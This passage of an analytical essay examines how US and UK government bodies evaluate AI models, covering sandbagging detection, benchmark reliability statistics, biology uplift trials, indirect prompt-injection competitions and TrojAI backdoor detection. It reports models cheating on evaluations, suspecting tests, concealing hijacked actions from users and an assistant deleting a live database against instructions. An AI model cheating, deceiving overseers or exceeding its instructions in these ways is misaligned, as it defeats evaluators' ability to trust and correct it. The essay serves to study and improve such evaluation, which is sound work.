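This makes sandbagging one of the easiest alignment questions to justify studying under a security mandate. The center can't report a reassuring result on biological, chemical or cyber risks without some reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could. The UK institute, AISI, tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game.

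### Three attempts to standardise the practice

In January 2026 the US center published a draft guide for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. It covers automated benchmarks, in which a program scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and the center concedes that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

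In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. A model can't look up answers that nobody has published, so blind data of this kind directly prevents much solution contamination. It does less about grader gaming, which exploits weaknesses in the scoring, and a model can still suspect a test when the questions are new to it.

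The international network's guidance of the same month builds on the NIST draft. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and what they want to measure. They should adjust prompts and settings on one part of the questions and keep another part, typically 20–30%, for the final result. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded. This would help prevent a laboratory from trying twenty sets of prompts and reporting only the most flattering one.

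To prevent and detect cheating, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and using AI scanners to search the transcripts, with human checks on a sample. It gives less guidance on evaluation awareness. Evaluators should report any awareness that a model states and discuss how it might affect validity. If a model doesn't mention being tested, they shouldn't conclude that it suspected nothing, but the network treats measuring unstated awareness as an open research problem.

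The guidance leaves out a great deal:

- tests of AI agents, though many of its practices apply to them
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- uplift studies and assessments by subject experts
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- the design of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

The exclusion of agents matters because they have the tools that make most cheating possible. The network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources for advice on agents. The exclusion of propensity evaluations matters most for alignment, since whether a model tends to cheat, deceive or sabotage is a question about propensity. And without advice on interpretation, an evaluator who finds that a model suspected it was being tested in 96% of cases knows to report that figure, but not how far to discount the evaluation's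 result.

Most of these omissions are reasonable in a first document for newcomers, and the network may cover the subjects later. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. That warning applies to the guidance too, because it starts with capability tests that a machine can score.

### A sound score and an unexamined tendency

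The US center, CAISI, fixed its own tests after the study. It says its coding evaluations now run offline, and its cyber evaluations allow internet access only for software installation and approved websites. The old CVE-Bench instructions included a warning that the model would "fail the interview" if it looked up exploits. Under the new instructions, the model may inspect the target's source code but must use the named flaw, and crashing the server any other way counts as a failure.

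The clearer rules could help alignment research, because a model that breaks an explicit rule can't have misunderstood an unstated one. But if the evaluator only marks the run as a failure, the results no longer distinguish a model that broke the rules from one that lacked the skill. The AI reviewers already flag attempts to cheat, so the center could fix this with little extra work by publishing the rate of attempts next to each score.

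It would not have to develop the method alone. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators on building such review tools. NIST's *Conclusion* (2025) suggests that these tools may have something in common with AI systems that monitor other AI systems in use. The measurement and alignment tasks overlap here, so work on measurement reduces the work needed for alignment.

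The overlap between valid measurement and safety ends once the score is right. Suppose a model tries to look up the answers in 10% of its runs, and the center disconnects it from the internet. The lookups then fail and the score is valid, but the model is as inclined to cheat as before. If a company later gives it an internet connection and a job whose results are hard to check, such as AI safety research, the valid score can't be used to predict whether it will take shortcuts.

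AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental fix, though it may not be easy, given that developers have known about the behaviour for more than a year. Developers would have to do the training, and someone would have to check whether it worked by deliberately leaving a loophole in a test and seeing which models use it. AISI does something similar when it gives models opportunities to sabotage research. But an evaluator whose task is to produce valid capability scores would treat the loophole as a defect and close it.

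## Reliability testing and where it stops short of safety

An agent can earn a valid score on one run and fail the same task the next day. A refund agent might approve a customer's request on three attempts and refuse it on two, with the same booking and rules each time. Measuring this variation clearly falls within the mandate of a standards laboratory, and the AI Action Plan names reliability as something evaluations assess. NIST's own risk framework treats validity and reliability as the basis of trustworthy AI, and it defines a reliable item as one that will "perform as required, without failure", for a set period under set conditions.

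In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), four researchers reminded NIST of that definition and asked that its guide to benchmark testing cover reliability as well as capability. The draft treats the number of times an evaluator runs each question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting the worst outcomes alongside the average. They also offered the same findings to a government inquiry on agent security in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*.

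### Fifteen models, two benchmarks, five runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control systems, and introduces twelve measures for them.

| Part | Question | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when run again? | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
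| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Asked for its confidence after each task and compared this with the result |
| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Had another AI model, GPT-4o, look for broken rules and grade their severity |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Such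 errors especially distort reliability measures, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents recovered well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

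Results on predictability depended on the measure. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

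Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would solve this problem, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they note that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so perfect scores on realistic tasks remain rare. Their data also suggest that reliability doesn't improve as fast as accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. However, two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general trend, and the study doesn't cover models released since May 2026.

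### What an average hides

Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 90% of runs. A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while B has an independent 90% chance of success on each run of every task. A company that runs the same task eight times will get very different results from the two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
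| Chance that all eight runs of a random task succeed | 90% | 43% |
| Chance that at least one of the eight succeeds | 90% | almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. Researchers call the chance that all *k* runs succeed "pass^k", and the chance that at least one succeeds "pass@k". For someone who wants one good proof out of eight attempts, pass@k is the relevant measure and B is the better choice. An airline that handles eight customers with the same problem needs pass^k, and it would prefer A because it can send the tenth kind of task to a person.

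The last row uses the Princeton group's formula. For each task,

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall figure is the average across tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

The formula originally gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, until four readers reported the mistake. The new version still scores agents too high when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. B's expected score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64. The group chose to describe the runs it observed instead of estimating what many more would show. Evaluators who want that estimate may not need the extra runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes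 a statistical model that uses five trials per task and closely tracks results from 80.

High consistency isn't necessarily good, because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always solves it. The least accurate of the 15 agents in the Princeton tracker solved only 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency was 0.80, the fifth highest. An agent that found the answers online on every run would also score well, which is one reason the group blocked several ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers.

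### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Repeated runs show how much an agent varies on the same question, but not how it would do on other questions. Evaluators often report a single "accuracy" without making clear whether they mean performance on the fixed set of questions tested or on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The center's staff wrote the report with another NIST laboratory.

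Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets the same 100 right and the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again won't change it. But 200 new questions of the same kind might be slightly easier or harder. If the original ones are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035

so the 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 43% to 57%. No number of reruns will narrow it. The evaluator needs more questions, or a statistical model that makes better use of the ones available.

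Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. Its general form here is

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + model effect + question effect

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same kind of equation to compare AI reviewers of scientific papers with human ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but its log-odds can take any value, so the effects can be added.

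The evaluator first decides which kind of accuracy to report, then collects answers from several AI models, preferably more than one from each model per question. Fitting the equation gives an effect for each AI model and each question. Suppose the overall level and one AI model's effect are both 1. On a question of average difficulty, with an effect of 0, the log-odds of a correct answer are 2, or an 88% chance. On a hard question with an effect of −2, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%.

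Statisticians treat the question effects as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimate its width from the data. They calculate generalized accuracy by averaging the predicted success rate over the whole distribution instead of over the benchmark's particular questions.

The NIST team applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond the accuracy estimates were similar whichever method they used, but NIST's *New Report* describes clear differences in the width of the 95% intervals:

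- For benchmark accuracy, the usual calculation from a simple average gave intervals that were much too wide, because it counted differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions were fixed.
- For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave valid but wide intervals. Running more trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, though evaluators can partly check these against the data. Some pairs of models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An official who ranks one above the other should therefore say which accuracy the ranking uses.

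The method can also separate agents like A from agents like B. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging logical arguments. This average does not reflect a difference between the tasks. The models were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task when they answered the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to the next.

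An alignment researcher could replace "the answer was correct" with "the model lied" and estimate how much lying depends on the model and how much on the scenario. Nothing in NIST's mandate would prevent this statistical work. But the estimates require some lies to be observed in testing, and the most serious behaviour may never occur in a test.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 300 independent opportunities to do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's records, and it never does. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

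0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about one in twenty. So with 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. A quick approximation of this limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3 billion | about 1 in a billion |

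At a rate of 1%, an agent that handles a million requests a day could delete the records of 10,000 customers daily and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

The last row matches a target in American aviation, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require a single aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error. Aircraft engineers instead trace each hazard to particular components and set a reliability target for each component. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, because evaluators don't know which of its internal parts would have to fail to cause a given hazard, or how often those parts fail.

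The 300 trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator wrote 60 scenarios and ran each five times, and each scenario either always or never triggers the harmful act, there were really only 60 trials. The limit then rises from 1% to about 5%. As with the 200 questions above, rerunning a scenario isn't a substitute for writing a new one. A clean result also covers only situations like those in the test, which is a serious restriction if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

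### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents for decades, argues that reliability and safety are different properties, and that engineers who treat them as the same will miss many accidents. Running more trials would not answer this objection.

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if anything went wrong. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst, when it had only started to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, even though no component had failed.

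Software can cause the same kind of accident in a spacecraft. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals. The software took them for a landing and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that the legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

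Unreliable behavior can also make a system safer. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that would have been dangerous to follow in the circumstances. They were unreliable in the sense that they didn't do what the procedures required.

Similar accidents could happen with AI agents. Suppose one agent at an online pharmacy holds any order with a new address until the customer confirms it, and another cancels any order that has been on hold for three days. A patient who has just gone into hospital doesn't see the confirmation request and loses a prescription. Both agents followed their instructions, and repeated tests of each one separately would not reveal the problem. An evaluator would have to test them together, with a customer who doesn't reply.

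Backups are the usual way to make a system more reliable, but they don't protect against a fault that every copy shares. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Similarly, a company that runs three copies of an AI model and takes a majority vote will get more consistent answers, but if training gave the model the wrong goal, all three copies will have it.

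The case that matters most for alignment is an agent with a wrong goal. An agent that refuses every valid refund is perfectly consistent, and it may refuse however the customer words the request, but its low accuracy would reveal the problem. An agent that issues every refund correctly but also copies the customers' details to an outsider is harder to catch. τ-bench counts a task as solved if the airline's database ends up in the right state, so this agent would get full marks for both accuracy and consistency.

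Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their study and warn that an agent can do well on consistency, robustness and calibration while still pursuing goals its user never intended.

### How much safety the other measures restore

The best reply to Leveson is that the Princeton measures cover more than consistency. They use GPT-4o to check the agent's whole conversation and its actions, not just the final state of the database, against rules such as verifying a customer's identity and not exposing other customers' data. This check could catch the agent that leaks details. Recent models broke these rules less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

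Rabanser and colleagues also argue that such tests could have given warning of real failures, including one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible because deletion is an obvious thing to test for, although the right test is easier to pick after the accident.

The way the group combines its safety measures is a weaker part of the reply. Its safety score is

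1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that wipes a database in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly scores 0.99. So does one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks. The second-ranked agent in the Princeton tracker broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with an average severity slightly above medium, and still has a safety score of 0.97.

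Because averages hide rare disasters, the researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score, publish frequency and severity separately, and recommend treating any decline as a reason not to deploy. An official therefore learns nothing about safety from the overall ranking and too little from the combined safety score alone.

The list of rules limits the test more than the formula does, because a judge can only look for harms that somebody thought of. In Leveson's approach, engineers start from the harm. They list the states that the whole system must never reach and work backwards to everything that could lead there, including parts that work correctly. An evaluator could write rules for AI agents this way, which would bring the test closer to a safety test. Existing benchmarks give evaluators little to build on. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of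 nearly 195,000 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The judge, GPT-4o, can also be wrong. It dates from 2024, and some of the agents it assessed are two years newer and considerably more capable. Adding more judges would help with random errors but not with shared blind spots, where the judges would be agreeing on what Caban calls "a distorted signal."

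Predictability adds less to a safety assessment than severity does. If an agent's reported confidence is informative, a company can catch many honest mistakes by having a person check the low-confidence cases. But the Princeton group measured confidence by asking the agent, and an agent that conceals what it has done can also report high confidence. The evaluator will notice only if the answer key or the judge reveals the fault. For deception, then, this measure depends on the agent's honesty, which is what an alignment researcher would want to test.

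NIST's definition allows reliability testing to cover more, because a reliable item must "perform as required", and the requirements can include not leaking data, not disabling oversight and not deceiving the user. A reliability test that included those requirements would measure part of alignment. The statistics in NIST AI 800-3 would work just as well for that test, but they can't be used to decide what the requirements should be. In the radiation case, an outside committee decided how much exposure was acceptable, while the Bureau of Standards maintained the unit. For AI agents, the developer or the customer usually writes the requirements, and a reliability laboratory that accepts them without question will give a high score to an agent that consistently follows a bad specification.

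## Security testing: misuse, hijacked agents and hidden triggers

Security testers assume that someone wants to cause harm, whereas reliability tests usually use ordinary customers with ordinary requests. An attacker may ask a model for help with a weapon, plant instructions in data that another person's agent will read, or tamper with a model before anyone uses it. All three threats fall within the US center's security mandate, and some of the test results are also relevant to alignment.

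### Uplift: people with and without a model

A model that answers hard questions about pathogens adds little danger if a quick web search gives the same answers. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames as how much risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to specify the actor, what that actor could do without the model, and which obstacle the model removes.

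In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

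Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group. The effect is a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

A ratio above 1 would mean uplift, so this one suggests that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed. But there were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, so finding no significant uplift is much weaker than finding no uplift. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13, or two and a half times the rate, to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

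The partial results, however, favor the AI group. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. I would still be surprised if the true effect were exactly zero.

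*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect when novices worked on a computer instead of at a laboratory bench.

| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology problems, up to 13 hours for the longest |
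| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Main result, with AI ÷ without | 0.79 for completing the core tasks | 4.16 for accuracy |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two results are compatible because a model can solve a written problem, but a person in a laboratory still needs manual skill and the right materials. The laboratory participants, including those with AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. An official could greatly overestimate what a novice can do with a model after seeing only the computer study, or miss how much planning the model can take over after seeing only the laboratory trial.

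Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so they are better guides to method than to the danger of current systems. They also measured what novices achieved with the models, which was less than the models could do. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than novices using them.

Results from smaller studies are even more open to dispute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023. Their results range from no significant difference among 15 teams to ratios of 1.70 and 2.53 for two Claude models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for significance, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is useful when few participants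 finish the task, but developers still have to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model.

The developer Reflection used a small trial as one input to such a decision. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it could show only which model helped more, not how much either one helped. Reflection itself notes the small sample and an outlier, which are further reasons not to treat the result as reassuring.

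A common standard could prevent some of these problems. On 24 November 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, its guide to evaluating uplift, and invited comments until 22 February 2027. The international network's July guidance had left out uplift studies, among other subjects. A guide would be most useful if it specified what the comparison group may use, how many participants a study needs for a null result to be informative, and whether evaluators should switch off a model's safeguards.

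### DualChem and the questions models answer anyway

Trials with people are slow, so evaluators also use benchmarks. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the US center. The government chose the subject, and experts wrote the 600 chemistry questions, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

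Scale presents DualChem partly as a way to study uplift, but a benchmark without human participants measures only how accurately a model answers questions. Estimating uplift from 67% accuracy would require knowing how well a novice with a search engine answers the same questions, and whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

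Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private, which protects against leaked answers, but the test could still become too easy for models as they improve.

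Scale also found that models often identified a dangerous use for a question and answered it anyway, which matters more for alignment than the accuracy figures. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this pattern. The models may be failing to do what their developers want, or the developers may have chosen to allow ambiguous chemistry questions to help honest chemists. An evaluator would have to compare each answer with the developer's own policy to tell which.

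Uplift testing provides little evidence about a model's aims, because a perfectly obedient model can greatly help a poisoner, and a model that aims to deceive its developer may be useless at chemistry.

### Agent hijacking: whose instructions count?

An agent is supposed to follow the instructions of its principal, the person or company it works for, but it also reads emails, websites and files that other people wrote. In a hijacking test, an attacker hides instructions in that material. The test is directly relevant to alignment because it shows whose instructions the agent follows.

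The US center worked on this before and after it dropped "safety" from its name. In April 2025 it joined a British-backed red-teaming contest as a co-judge, according to Gray Swan AI (2025), the security company that hosted the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to violate their policies more than 60,000 times.

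The center helped design the analysis for a later competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

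Even a rate of 0.5% can be a risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a false match grows with the number of faces searched.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per success | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
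| 0.5% | 200 | 5% | 39% |
| 8.5% | 12 | 59% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and copy what works. Still, the gap between the models is large enough to matter to a buyer. Capability was only weakly related to robustness, so a company can't assume that the most capable agent is the hardest to hijack.

The percentages reflect the conditions of the competition more than ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than usual, including the agent's conversation so far, and call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Attackers with several turns might do better. A few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

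Open competitions are worth this trouble because fixed tests go out of date. Developers can train a model to resist a published list of attacks, and a score near zero on that list then doesn't show that the model resists new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers who want attacks that stay informative should therefore collect them against the most robust models. CAISI receives the competition data for its own tests.

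Three of the paper's co-authors are on the center's staff, and two of them, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, also wrote the center's study of cheating on evaluations. The two lines of work support each other, because people who know how to read an agent's logs for one fault can look for another. Work on the subject is also well established elsewhere in the agency. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems that concentrates on agents.

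The attack had to be hidden from the user, so a successful one usually left the user with a misleading account of what the agent had done. This brings the test close to a test of deception, but the agent misled the user because an attacker had steered it, which is weak evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. An agent could also resist every attacker and still pursue a goal that its principal never intended. Testers also need to measure whether the agent still does its job, because an agent that ignored everything it read would be impossible to hijack but nearly useless.

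### TrojAI and models trained to misbehave on a cue

Hijacking an agent requires access to what it reads, but an attacker with access to the model's training can instead plant a trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen cue appears. Security researchers call such a model trojaned or backdoored. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find ways to detect such models, and NIST ran the tests.

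In the opening round, research teams received about a thousand image classifiers that recognised invented traffic signs. Half of them misread a sign whenever it carried a particular mark, and the rest were clean. Without the mark, both kinds were more than 99% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't separate them. The teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran these on models the teams hadn't seen. Later rounds moved on to text and eventually to large language models.

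For each model, a detector had to give a probability *p* that somebody had planted a trigger. One of NIST's measures, cross-entropy, charges a penalty of

−ln(*p*) if the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

and averages the penalties. A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. One that gives a trojaned model a 90% probability pays only 0.11, but one that gives it 1% pays 4.6. The measure therefore punishes false confidence, which matters if an agency is going to install a model on the detector's advice.

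Much of the work on detecting trojans used two approaches. In weight analysis, researchers train a detector on the numerical weights of many models known to be clean or trojaned. In trigger inversion, they search for a small change to the input that reliably produces the wrong output. The better detectors did far better than chance on many of the test sets. But weight analysis needs labelled examples of similar models, which an agency won't have for a new commercial system. Trigger inversion becomes much harder when the trigger could be any phrase and the misbehaviour could be almost anything.

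IARPA's final report on the programme describes detection as useful but unfinished. It also highlights "natural" trojans, which are cues that make a model fail even though nobody planted them. They complicate the task because a detector that finds one has found a real weakness in a model labelled clean.

A good score in such a test may also mean little outside it, because half of the models in the opening round were trojaned. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half the models are trojaned, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only one model in a thousand is trojaned, a scan of 100,000 models will produce 90 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the warnings are correct.

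Alignment researchers are interested in this work because a model that behaves well until it detects a sign that nobody is watching would resemble a trojaned one. When a trigger is planted, the tester knows which models are trojaned, what the cue is and what the model should do when it appears, and can train a clean model for comparison. But if a model learns to deceive in ordinary training, nobody chose the cue. It may be as diffuse as a suspicion of being tested, and every version of the model may share the fault, which would leave no clean one for comparison. Researchers could try a detector that finds planted triggers on such a model, but they can't assume it would succeed as often as it did in TrojAI.

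### Can a security test establish safety?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, would object to calling a system safe on the basis of much of this work. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and weakened their meanings. A safety engineer has to show that a particular system, in a particular use, keeps the risk of harm below a threshold that society has accepted. Officials lower the standard of proof if they accept a capability test instead, because it shows only how a model did on a set of tasks, often with no particular use in mind.

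Khlaaf and West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and public institutions should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West think the supposed AI arms race with China has let technologists do both.

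The objection applies to all the tests above. Hong and colleagues can estimate an uplift of 1.4, but their trial can't determine whether that is too much. A hijacking rate of 0.5% is just as hard to judge. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year on a hospital's scheduling agent, that rate implies about 50 successes. The harm could range from the nuisance of altered lunch bookings to deaths from cancelled operations. The competition measured the success rate, but an official would also need the number of attempts, the harm from each success and a limit on total harm.

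Restoring "safety" to the center's name wouldn't satisfy Khlaaf and West, because they also criticise the AI field for confusing safety with alignment. Their main concern is military and critical systems, where established thresholds exist. It is much less clear what a single threshold would cover for a general-purpose chatbot with millions of uses. That weakens their case for applying old standards directly, but a benchmark score still isn't evidence of acceptable risk.

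Singhal treats security as the enforcement of an owner's policy and reaches a similar conclusion, comparing such security to a gun in a locked safe. The lock keeps the gun from everyone except the owner, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and what the owner does. A clean security report can make people feel protected without reducing the danger they face.

A strong argument for security testing is that ordinary safety statistics assume failures turn up by chance. Suppose an agent fails on one input in ten million. A tester who draws three million inputs at random has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing the failure, and may reasonably call it rare. An attacker who searches for that input can find it and then use it every day. The usual failure rate doesn't measure this risk, nor would it measure the risk from a model that chose when to misbehave. Safety standards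 expect designers to foresee misuse, but designers who list likely misuses will miss many that hundreds of motivated people would find.

Specialists want more of this testing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used interviews and a workshop to ask leaders in industry, government and civil society what would improve AI security. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND therefore had the paper independently reviewed. The ranking is decent evidence of what insiders value, but it can't show that red-teaming makes the public safer.

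The reply is a good argument against dropping security testing, but it doesn't refute Khlaaf and West's main point. One successful attack disproves a developer's claim that an agent can't leak patient records, while a failed attack proves much less, since the next attacker may be better. A government office can therefore use adversarial tests to reject bad safety claims even if nobody has set a threshold. To accept a claim, it also needs a defined use, an estimate of the harm and a threshold chosen by someone other than the developer.

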